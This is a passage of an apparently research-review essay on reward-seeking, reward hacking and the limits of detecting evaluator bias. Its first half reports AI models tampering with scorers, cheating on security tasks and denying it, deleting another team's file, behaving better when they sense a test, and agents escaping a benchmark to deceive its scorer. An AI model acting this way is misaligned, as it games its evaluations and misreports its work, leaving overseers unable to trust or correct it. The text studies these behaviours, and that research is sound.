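In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models and had an automated investigator question them. With up to ten guesses per model, the investigator identified the behaviour about 37 percent of the time, and more than 50 percent with the best tools. It did much better with behaviours taught through documents than with those taught through example conversations. There would not normally be documents describing a bias that a model learns from real scores, so auditors would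 probably find such a bias harder to trace.

Developers have also missed problems in models they released. After cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as the incidents did. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a security exercise with no legitimate solution.

### Setting the evaluator against the developer

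Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model comes to aim at the score when nobody has deliberately trained it to. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several points in a reinforcement learning run that targeted only capabilities, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on documents in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers longer for-loops. They trained a second copy on documents in which the preferences were reversed.

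Their measure, the *grader gap*, is the rate of list comprehensions in the first copy minus the rate in the second. The table uses invented rates to show how the gap distinguishes three kinds of model.

| Kind of model | Grader favours comprehensions, developer favours loops | Grader favours loops, developer favours comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a habit of using comprehensions | 70% | 70% | 0 |
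| Follows the grader | 95% | 5% | +90 |
| Follows the developer | 5% | 95% | −90 |

This design addresses the problem of the model that stops giving compliments to please its users. Both copies read about both styles, so a general effect of the documents should cancel out. The model also cannot satisfy the grader and the developer at once. In other comparisons, the researchers replaced the developer with users or with a fictional EU regulation.

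The grader gap tended to grow from the early to the late versions of o3, while the gaps in comparisons without a grader stayed much flatter and close to zero. If later versions had simply learned the documents better, or become more obedient to any authority, the gaps without a grader should probably have grown too.

The model's beliefs about graders also affected its honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Its beliefs about what graders reward had a much larger effect on whether it kept the promise in the late version than in the early one. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. A model like this may be honest only as long as it believes that graders reward honesty, so good results on an honesty test may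 not carry over to settings where it believes otherwise.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with a known disposition. They trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks each version showed its largest gap for the authority it had learned to favour. Another version, which the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to exploit flawed scores, had a gap of 86 points. The original model also had a gap, of 33 points, so this tendency is not confined to models that researchers have trained to exploit scores.

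The o3 results are the best evidence here that ordinary reinforcement learning can increase adoption, though they come from a single training run. They do not show that the model values the score for its own sake, because a model might also follow the grader for other reasons, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues count both motives as *reward-seeking*. The results count against the view that reward only instills habits, but they fit Turner's account of reinforcement. If thinking about the grader helps a model find answers that score well, training will make that thinking more common.

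### When exploiting a score changes other behaviour

*Reward hacking* usually means exploiting a flaw in the score without doing what the designers wanted. It doesn't require reward-seeking. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can learn to skip difficult software tests as a narrow habit, without reasoning about how anyone scores its work. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may behave well if it believes graders reward good behaviour.

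Learning to exploit scores can nevertheless affect a model's behaviour in settings unrelated to the original flaw. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of a model trained on real coding tasks from the environments the company uses to build its products. The model learned to exploit the scoring and became misaligned more broadly. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* (2026) reports that the blatant misalignment almost disappeared when the researchers told the model that reward hacking was acceptable. Anthropic calls this *inoculation prompting* and already uses it to train Claude. The company did not consider the misaligned models dangerous, because standard safety tests could still detect their behaviour, but warned that this might change as models become more capable.

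Telling a model that an exploit is acceptable doesn't change the score the exploit earns, so the difference must come from what the model learns about the exploit. A model rewarded for cheating when its instructions forbid or don't mention it may learn that it is the sort of system that breaks rules, but using a permitted exploit breaks no rule. In a related result, Azarbal and colleagues found that exploits became more common when they trained a model on honest programs and removed the instruction that had encouraged exploits.

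This kind of spread is neither reproduction nor adoption, because the evaluator never rewarded the wider misbehaviour and it may not raise the model's score. Knowing every error in an evaluator would therefore not be enough to predict everything a model learns from exploiting them.

Other experiments suggest that how far exploiting spreads depends on the model. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on fairly harmless exploits went on to use exploits that required serious harm and evading oversight, though the models' awareness of being tested may have played a role. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to exploit these problems through reinforcement learning. In separate tests with example answers, the tendency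 to use exploits spread across problems much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, news outlets reported that some of the newest models cheat much less than others. Their reports drew on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark gives AI agents ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

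| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the leading models could easily change, but the gap between them and the models at the bottom is real. The benchmark compares 20 models and does not follow a trend over time, though Opus 5.5 did much better than Opus 5. It also measures what agents do, not what they aim at. The agent that deleted the other team's file may have been careless about side effects rather than aiming at a higher score.

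Rates vary greatly between tests, partly because the tests count different things. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports rates from 0 to 13.9 percent for 13 models on tasks that require several steps with software tools. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2 percent of them.

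Security exercises produce much more cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on such tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 security tasks and found that 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The models passed 41.5 percent of their attempts, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. A strict warning cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more.

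Some agents have done more than take shortcuts that a task left open. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a security benchmark and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Faisal recounts that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Planning how to deceive the scorer is hard to describe as a narrow habit. But the agents may have sought a high score because the task asked for one, so the incident does not show that they valued the score for its own sake.

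A low cheating rate can also depend on whether the model believes it is being measured. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested two of Anthropic's models on a task designed to tempt them into a shortcut. Adding a sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate programming task whose scoring had real flaws.

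These were quick tests, and the author calls the results very tentative. The drop would be expected from a model that pursues whatever it believes the evaluator favours, but also from one that takes the added sentence as a hint that the user wants honest work, much as a model might stop giving compliments to please its users. Repeating the test with documents in which the grader's preferences conflict with the user's, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, could help separate the two explanations.

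## Why judgements alone cannot reveal a shared bias

Most of the experiments described so far had a second measure to compare with the score. Wang and colleagues knew the size of the bonus because they had added it, and Obermeyer and colleagues could compare patients' costs with their diagnoses. But developers who have only an evaluator's verdicts can see q + b once the noise has averaged out, but not how the total divides into quality and bias. If a teacher's marks for a long essay average 7, the essay may deserve 7, or it may deserve 6 and have gained a point for its length.

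A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. Unlimited marks from this teacher would identify the 7, but not the 6 or the extra point. Adding a second teacher would reveal only the biases on which the two differ. Lamparth and colleagues proved a separate limit for fixed audit sets, which holds even when developers know the true quality of every answer in the set.

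### One pass rate, several explanations

Suppose a judge passes or fails each of a model's answers. Its *sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. If t is the true pass rate, meaning the share of answers that really are correct, the judge's pass rate is

p = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity).

The first term counts the correct answers the judge passes, and the second counts the incorrect ones it passes. Fiedler (2026) uses this identity in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* to show that a raw pass rate is generally a biased estimate of a model's accuracy. The table gives three judges that would each pass 60 percent of answers.

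| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | True pass rate | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Lenient | 0.9 | 0.7 | 50% | 60% |
| Strict | 0.75 | 1.0 | 80% | 60% |

A million more verdicts would measure the observed 60 percent pass rate more precisely, but they would not show which row is correct. If we know nothing about the judge, the true pass rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Assuming that sensitivity and specificity are both at least 0.8 narrows the range to 50–75 percent, but the verdicts cannot test that assumption, because it is compatible with any observed pass rate.

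The same ambiguity affects rising pass rates during training. If the lenient judge's pass rate rises from 60 to 72 percent, the model may now be right 70 percent of the time instead of 50. Or it may still be right half the time but have learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepts, reducing the judge's specificity on its answers from 0.7 to 0.46.

Developers who know the judge's error rates can solve the identity for t:

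t = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the lenient judge this gives 0.3/0.6, or 50 percent. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan-Gladen correction. Its denominator is J, which also determines whether training succeeds in Rad and colleagues' analysis of faulty checkers. The smaller J is, the more the correction magnifies errors. An error of two percentage points in p moves the estimate of t by about three points when J is 0.6 and by 20 points when J is 0.1.

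Fiedler found values that low in practice. When the language model Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its J was about 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Applying one set of error rates to both answering models can then reverse their ranking, as it did with apparent confidence in one biology comparison.

The judge's error rates have to be measured on answers with correct labels, which usually come from people. If those people make exactly the same mistakes as the lenient judge, the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity will both be 1, and the correction will leave the estimate at 60 percent.

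### Splitting behaviour into aims and errors

The problem is more general than pass rates. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do. They assume the machine already knows what a person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

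They describe the person with two components. A *reward function* represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. A *planner* turns any reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the person if together they produce the observed behaviour. For a human rater, the behaviour is the set of choices between answers, the reward function corresponds to quality, and the planner's systematic errors correspond to bias.

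Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every behaviour. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question. Three *degenerate* decompositions fit anyone:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed script.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always picks the action they value least.

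Suppose a rater always chooses an answer that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it. The first three rows below are the degenerate decompositions, and the fourth is a more natural description.

| Value of agreeing | Value of correcting | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Always picks the agreeing answer |
| 1 | 0 | Picks the more valuable answer |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the less valuable answer |
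| 0 | 1 | Tries to pick the more valuable answer, but mistakes agreement for accuracy |

All four predict the same choice every time, but they differ on what an assistant should do for this person. *Regret* is the value lost compared with the best possible action. Suppose one answer is worth 1 to the rater and the other −1, and the assistant does not know which is which. If it always agrees, its regret may be 2, the worst possible. If it corrects half the time, its average regret is 1 in either case, and any other proportion gives a higher average in one of the cases. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show more generally that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its regret at least half the worst possible.

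Even perfectly rational behaviour does not fully reveal a person's values. Adding the same constant to every value changes no choices, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour determines the reward function only up to an adjustment that depends on the person's situation. Observing a rational person in enough different environments can remove the harmful part of this ambiguity. This does not work for someone whose errors are unknown, because each new choice could reflect either an aim or a mistake.

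Researchers can always find a reward function that fits observed behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability reproduces any such behaviour perfectly. Reward models rely on a similar assumption, since the Bradley-Terry formula treats a rater's choices as what the rater wants plus noise. This is close to the second degenerate decomposition.

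### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a decomposition by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner from the simplest compatible decomposition on its reward function gives the person's behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into any of the three degenerate decompositions. The degenerate decompositions are therefore never much more complex than the simplest one.

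A sensible decomposition of a person's behaviour into values and a planner has an opposite of almost the same program length. In the opposite, every value has its sign reversed, and the planner reverses the signs again before choosing. The behaviour is unchanged, but the person now supposedly wants the reverse. A preference for short programs cannot reliably separate the two decompositions.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible decompositions are much more complex than degenerate ones. They argue that a sensible decomposition must contain a lot of detail about bias, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

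This part of the argument is weaker, because human behaviour is so complicated that a detailed decomposition could still be the shortest way to generate it, particularly if the brain does represent goals separately from plans. The argument need not rule out using simplicity in physics, where "laws" that merely list the universe's past events also fit those events, because physicists can test rival laws on new events. Compatible decompositions, however, predict the same behaviour everywhere and differ only on which parts of it are mistakes. Simplicity might therefore exclude some absurd decompositions, but the sensible one and its opposite are about equally simple.

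### Modelling mistakes

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 experiments on learning from human preferences, had reached a similar conclusion less formally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined trying to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. He called this the easy version because it removes every difficulty of data and computation, but he still considered it wide open.

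A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces that person's behaviour, including the mistakes. To do better than the person, a system must discard the mistaken parts, and it can identify them only through a model of human error. Ordinary machine learning cannot supply that model, because it rewards accurate predictions of what people do, and those predictions contain no information about which decisions were good.

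Existing methods usually assume that people choose well, apart from random noise. Christiano thought this assumption was adequate for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city or running a company. He also doubted that the question of what a person's goals are always has an answer. The most principled account of what the human brain optimises might be reproductive success, which is not what people mean by a person's goals.

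### How much the replies restore

These are worst-case results. The regret bound implies that an assistant would fail badly under some reward function, not that anyone is likely to have that reward function. Few people would believe that a rater wants the opposite of everything they choose, so there is good reason not to treat all decompositions as equally likely. But that reason comes from prior knowledge about people rather than from the rater's choices, so it supports the claim that choices alone are not enough.

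Some questions also have the same answer under every compatible decomposition. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites work from 2021 showing that researchers can sometimes predict how people would behave in new circumstances without identifying their rewards. That would help developers predict an evaluator's verdicts, but it would not help them decide which verdicts are wrong.

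A second reply is that people routinely recognise one another's mistakes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people share *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they did not get from observation alone. Agreement can help a machine too, within limits that Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, make precise. They give each rater a trust value a and extend the Bradley-Terry formula to

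P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (s(A) − s(B)))).

A rater with a trust value of a = 1 follows the formula, one with a = 0 answers at random, and one with a = −1 tends to prefer the worse answer. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we cannot tell from the comparisons alone which raters are reliable and which tend to prefer the worse answer. In simulations with four raters, the direction the algorithm learned depended on its starting point.

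| Raters | Correct direction, scores starting at zero | Correct direction, scores starting at large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

Starting from zero makes the algorithm follow the majority, so its result is right only when the majority is right. This helps considerably when a few raters are unreliable in ways the others are not. It does not correct a bias that all the raters share, such as a preference for long answers, because the formula would treat that bias as part of the common score.

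The most promising reply is that modest assumptions may be enough. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated agents that moved around small grids to reach rewarding squares. Some agents chose perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or biased in other ways, with or without added noise. The algorithms were designed to infer both an agent's way of planning and its goals, assuming that it planned in the same way across similar tasks. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals.

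| Further assumption | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses perfectly | 67.0% |
| The agent chooses well, with random noise | 79.7% |
| Planning is learned from some tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planning is learned, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Planning is learned, without that starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without an assumption that the agent is fairly competent, an algorithm cannot distinguish an agent that pursues its goals from one that pursues their opposite. With that assumption, the algorithm performed well even without being given the agent's bias in advance. Shah and colleagues were more cautious, because replacing an exact planner with a neural network reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it.

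Assuming that human raters are competent overall is reasonable and rules out the absurd decompositions, but a competent rater can still overrate a particular feature, such as length. Tasks with known rewards could reveal that bias, but this method requires ground truth for those tasks and assumes that raters have the same bias on other tasks. Shah and colleagues call the assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks a strong one.

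More recent methods also depend on assumptions from outside the data. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) obtains guarantees about the inferred reward by assuming that people choose better actions more often, according to a fixed formula. The paper acknowledges that people would have to estimate the value of each action perfectly to follow this formula exactly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) treats raters' choices as less reliable in contexts where cognitive biases are likely, so someone must first decide which contexts those are. Not all prior knowledge helps. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that adding some knowledge of the true reward leaves its analysis of what behaviour can reveal largely unchanged.

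### Testing the evaluator instead of watching

Experiments on the evaluator can sometimes reveal what passive observation cannot. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. In one version, the user sees a success correctly with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option that succeeds at rate m then appears to succeed at rate

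u × m + v × (1 − m),

which is the judge's pass rate again. With u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, an option that works half the time seems to work 60 percent of the time. A biased user therefore behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really does succeed 60 percent of the time. When the researchers trained classifiers to tell simulated users of the two kinds apart from as many as 800 choices, the classifiers were right 50 percent of the time, no better than chance.

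The researchers then considered *confirmation bias*, in which users discount failures more heavily the more they already believe in an option. They forced an option to fail several times in a row. Unbiased users gave up on it, while biased users kept choosing it, and in simulations this separated the two groups within 16 to 27 rounds. Biechy and colleagues note that so many forced failures would be far too disruptive for real people. Forcing failures also can't reveal the fixed misperception in their first model if v is zero, meaning that the user never mistakes a failure for a success.

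The experiment works because the researchers set the outcome in those rounds themselves, so they know the truth. This adds a small amount of ground truth rather than extracting more information from the user's ordinary choices. Only someone who can arrange cases with known answers can use this method.

### Reporting the truth or what the evaluator would believe

A capable model may know things that its evaluator does not, so another approach is to ask the model. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the difficulty of this using an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. The videos look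 the same, but the system could predict them only by working out what would really happen.

The developers add a *reporter*, a part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well:

- A *direct translator* converts what the system has worked out about the vault into an answer.
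- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator both answer every training question correctly, so they earn the same score. Their answers differ only when a thief has fooled the camera, and people cannot reliably label those cases. If people mislabel some of the training questions, the human simulator scores higher. With 20 mistaken labels among 1,000 questions, the direct translator loses marks on 20 questions and the human simulator on none. The human simulator answers according to the evaluator's beliefs, so it will also repeat biases that never affected a training label.

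Christiano and colleagues go through a series of remedies and look for a way each could fail.

| Proposal | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| One person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and labels the result | The reporter could imitate a more thorough observer who would notice any trick a person could devise |
| AI assistants extend people's knowledge before they label cases | The system may learn facts that even people with assistance have not discovered |
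| People adopt whichever model of the world best predicts the videos | That model may have no recognisable concept of a diamond |
| Training favours simpler reporters | If the system's own concepts are complex enough, translating them is harder than imitating a person |
| Training favours reporters that need less computation | Imitating a person may take less computation than translating |
| Training penalises inconsistent answers across many situations | The reporter could learn which answers look consistent to people |

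The first three proposals try to obtain better labels, and the rest try to favour the direct translator when the labels alone cannot do so. Christiano and colleagues reject any proposal for which they can imagine a plausible failure, so the table does not show that these methods would usually fail. They thought penalties on computation and inconsistency deserved more research, and Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that a solution exists even for the worst case. Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong students succeeded, which offers some encouragement, but those students had not learned to predict their supervisors' mistakes.

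This approach has an advantage over inferring what people want from their behaviour, because developers can also examine how the model computes its answers. The approach also assumes that the question has a true answer. Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to clear facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and leave aside the complexity of human values.

### Costly, late or missing ground truth

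Whether developers can find a shared bias therefore depends on why they lack ground truth. In the first situation, ground truth exists but is expensive to obtain. Experts could check whether a few hundred answers are correct, and so measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity. This would identify the bias, at least for answers like the ones they checked. The main obstacle is the cost, which rises as answers become harder to verify, and which developers have to pay again when training changes the kind of answers the model gives.

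In the second situation, ground truth arrives late. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends only after deciding on release, and an investor finds out years later whether advice was sound. Such outcomes can eventually expose a bias that every evaluator had shared, but by then the developers may have trained several more models on the same scores. The developers also see only the results of decisions that someone acted on, as in the earlier bail example. If the vault's owner discovers years later that the diamond is a fake, the discovery will improve the next evaluator without recovering the real one.

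In the third situation, the target is itself a matter of judgement, so there is no separate ground truth. For example, no measurement could show that everyone is wrong about whether a reply is suitably polite. Developers can still choose a standard, such as what raters would say after discussion and reflection, and count the difference from the raters' first verdicts as bias. A different standard might give a different bias. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a study of a well-known gambling puzzle in which people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. We cannot tell from the choices alone whether the argument corrected a mistake or introduced one.

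Many evaluations mix questions of fact and judgement. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a chair that someone secretly replaces piece by piece. Whether it is still the same chair is partly a matter of definition, but anyone who says it looks the same because nothing has happened to it is wrong. Similarly, a teacher's single mark for an essay covers both how engaging it is, which may depend entirely on its readers, and whether its quotations are accurate, which is a question of fact.

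## What can stand in for ground truth

Developers without ground truth can still look for a bias if they substitute an assumption for the ground truth. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto et al., 2021) reviews methods that correct biased labels this way. Some assume a distribution of true labels for each group, while others assume a causal account of how the bias arose, which usually nobody can verify. Methods for language-model judges also need assumptions, but some of these are much easier to check.

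### Quality and a taste for elaborate answers

Many judges prefer elaborate answers. A common remedy adds a bonus for elaboration to the Bradley-Terry formula, then estimates the bonus and the quality of each answer from the judge's comparisons. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the comparisons contain no information about the size of this bonus.

Suppose an elaborate answer beats a plain one 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a lead of one point. The table lists three explanations that fit this result equally well.

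| Quality lead of the elaborate answer | Bonus for elaboration | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% |
| −1 | 2 | 73% |

Comparing more answers does not help separate the quality of elaborate answers from the bonus the judge gives them for being elaborate. If one explanation fits the data, another that rates every elaborate answer a point higher in quality and makes the bonus a point smaller fits equally well, because each answer's total and every predicted win rate stay the same. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians have known about this kind of problem for decades, but people who correct judges often report the bonus as if they had measured it.

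They also checked the result on 48 pools of answers, using verdicts from four judges. For each value of the bonus they tried, they refitted the quality of every answer and calculated how probable the fitted model made the judge's actual verdicts. They measured the differences in *nats*, the units of the natural logarithm, where one nat means that one value of the bonus makes the verdicts 2.72 times as probable as another. In all 48 pools the difference was 0.0000 nats, even though the largest pools had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

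The remedy still produces an estimate because it starts by assuming that quality is unrelated to elaboration. It then treats most of any advantage elaborate answers have as the result of bias. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on that assumption.

Xu and colleagues first tested the correction on data designed to satisfy its assumption. They built answers from true and false statements and added empty elaboration to some answers, regardless of accuracy. Fifteen judges compared the answers. The correction raised the share of the five best answers that Llama-3.1-8B identified from 50 to 82 percent, and four other cheap judges gained 20 to 27 percentage points. Most of the stronger judges had already identified all five without it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred plain answers, the correction lowered the share from 93 to 87 percent.

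The results were mixed on existing datasets, where longer answers may really be better.

| Dataset | Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, pairs whose worse answer is superficially attractive | Agreement with people's choices | 58% | 86% |
| SummEval, summaries of articles | Share of the best summaries found | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar, seven answers to each prompt | Share of the best two answers found | 58% | 52% |

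In the LLMBar test, the researchers fitted the correction to human labels, so the gain is evidence that removing a real bias helps. It doesn't show that comparisons alone can reveal a bias. In SummEval, people gave longer summaries higher scores, so the correction removed some real quality. The loss on Nectar is harder to interpret because GPT-4 produced the reference ranking and may favour longer responses.

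In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold, which lay between 0.22 and 0.60 depending on the set-up. Developers can't calculate this correlation without knowing the quality of the answers.

### Two ways to check the bonus

Xu and colleagues propose writing the same content in a plain and an elaborate version and having a judge compare them. Their quality cancels out in the comparison, which leaves the judge's bonus for elaborate writing. That bonus is one point if the elaborate version wins 73 percent of the time, averaged suitably over both orders of presentation.

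The 48 pools already contained such pairs, so the researchers could analyse the same verdicts twice. The first analysis let each answer have its own quality, and the second required the two versions of each text to have equal quality. The table shows how much better the best value of the bonus fits the verdicts than the worst, among values within one point of the estimate.

| Texts in the pool | Each answer has its own quality | Both versions have equal quality |
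|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 0.0 nats | 30.8 nats |
| 25 | 0.0 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 0.0 nats | 172.7 nats |

A difference of 172.7 nats means the best value makes the verdicts about 10⁷⁵ times as probable as the worst does. Since both analyses use the same verdicts, the whole gain comes from assuming the two versions are equally good. That assumption was reasonable here because the added clauses had no content. In ordinary writing, lengthening a text can also change its content, as it did in one of the edited pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues. The method would then count any real improvement as bias.

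The other proposal uses a small set of trusted labels from people or a stronger judge. Developers apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with these labels at least as well as the original scores do. Xu and colleagues tested this rule on 60 pools and drew 100 different sets of labels for each, which made 6,000 decisions. The rule wrongly applied the correction twice with five labels and never with ten or more.

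Repeated decisions about the same pool are not independent, so the true error rate could still be as high as 6 percent of pools. The rule is also cautious, and when elaboration was misleading the judge, it applied the correction in only 34 percent of cases with ten labels and 59 percent with 40. Its safety depends on where the labels come from. If they come from a stronger judge with the same bias toward elaboration, a useful correction will look harmful.

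### Why swapping the order works

Judges can also favour the answer they see first, or the one they see second. Developers can measure this bias from comparisons alone by showing each pair in both orders. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, give a short derivation. Let L be answer A's lead in score over answer B, and k the bonus for coming first. The log-odds that the judge chooses A are

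L + k when A comes first

L − k when A comes second.

The average of the two log-odds is L, and half their difference is k. Suppose the judge chooses A 88 percent of the time when A comes first and 50 percent when it comes second. The log-odds are 2 and 0, so L and k are both 1. With only the first order, any L and k that add up to 2 would fit.

The method works for position because an answer can be moved without changing its content. It would not work for elaborateness, because an elaborate answer is elaborate in every comparison. The method assumes that order has no effect on quality, which is hard to dispute, and that the judge's preference for a position is equally strong in both orders. Among the judges that Xu and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-chat strongly favoured the second answer and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first.

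Swapping the order leaves every other bias in place, because L still combines quality with any bonus for length or style. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a majority vote over both orders found 61 percent of the best answers, the same as with no correction.

The choice of questions can hide other information too. Zhang and colleagues prove that raters who must choose between two answers reveal nothing about how often they would have called a tie. If A wins 60 percent of the time, every rater may have had a definite preference, or 20 percent may have preferred A while the other 80 percent saw no difference and split evenly. Letting raters declare a tie solves this problem.

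### Raters who check one another

Comparing several raters' answers can reveal their errors even when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the classic method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, with errors in patients' records in mind. Their algorithm estimates the true answers from the raters' reports, uses those estimates to calculate each rater's error rates, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

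A simple case shows where the information comes from. Three raters answer yes or no to many questions. Each has a fixed accuracy, the same for both answers, and their mistakes are independent. If two raters have accuracies a₁ and a₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Let g₁₂ be twice this agreement minus one. Then g₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1), and the three pairs of raters give three such equations. Solving them for the first rater gives

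(2a₁ − 1)² = g₁₂ × g₁₃ / g₂₃.

| Pair of raters | Agreement | g |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 74% | 0.48 |
| First and third | 66% | 0.32 |
| Second and third | 62% | 0.24 |

With these figures the right-hand side is 0.64, so 2a₁ − 1 is 0.8 and the first rater is right 90 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 and 70 percent for the other two. The square root could also be −0.8, and ruling that out requires assuming that most raters do better than chance.

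The formula for estimating accuracy from agreement fails badly if raters make the same mistakes. Suppose two raters always give the same answers and are right 70 percent of the time, while a third works independently and is right 90 percent of the time. Each of the first two agrees with the third 66 percent of the time. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100 percent for the first two and 66 percent for the third.

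### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

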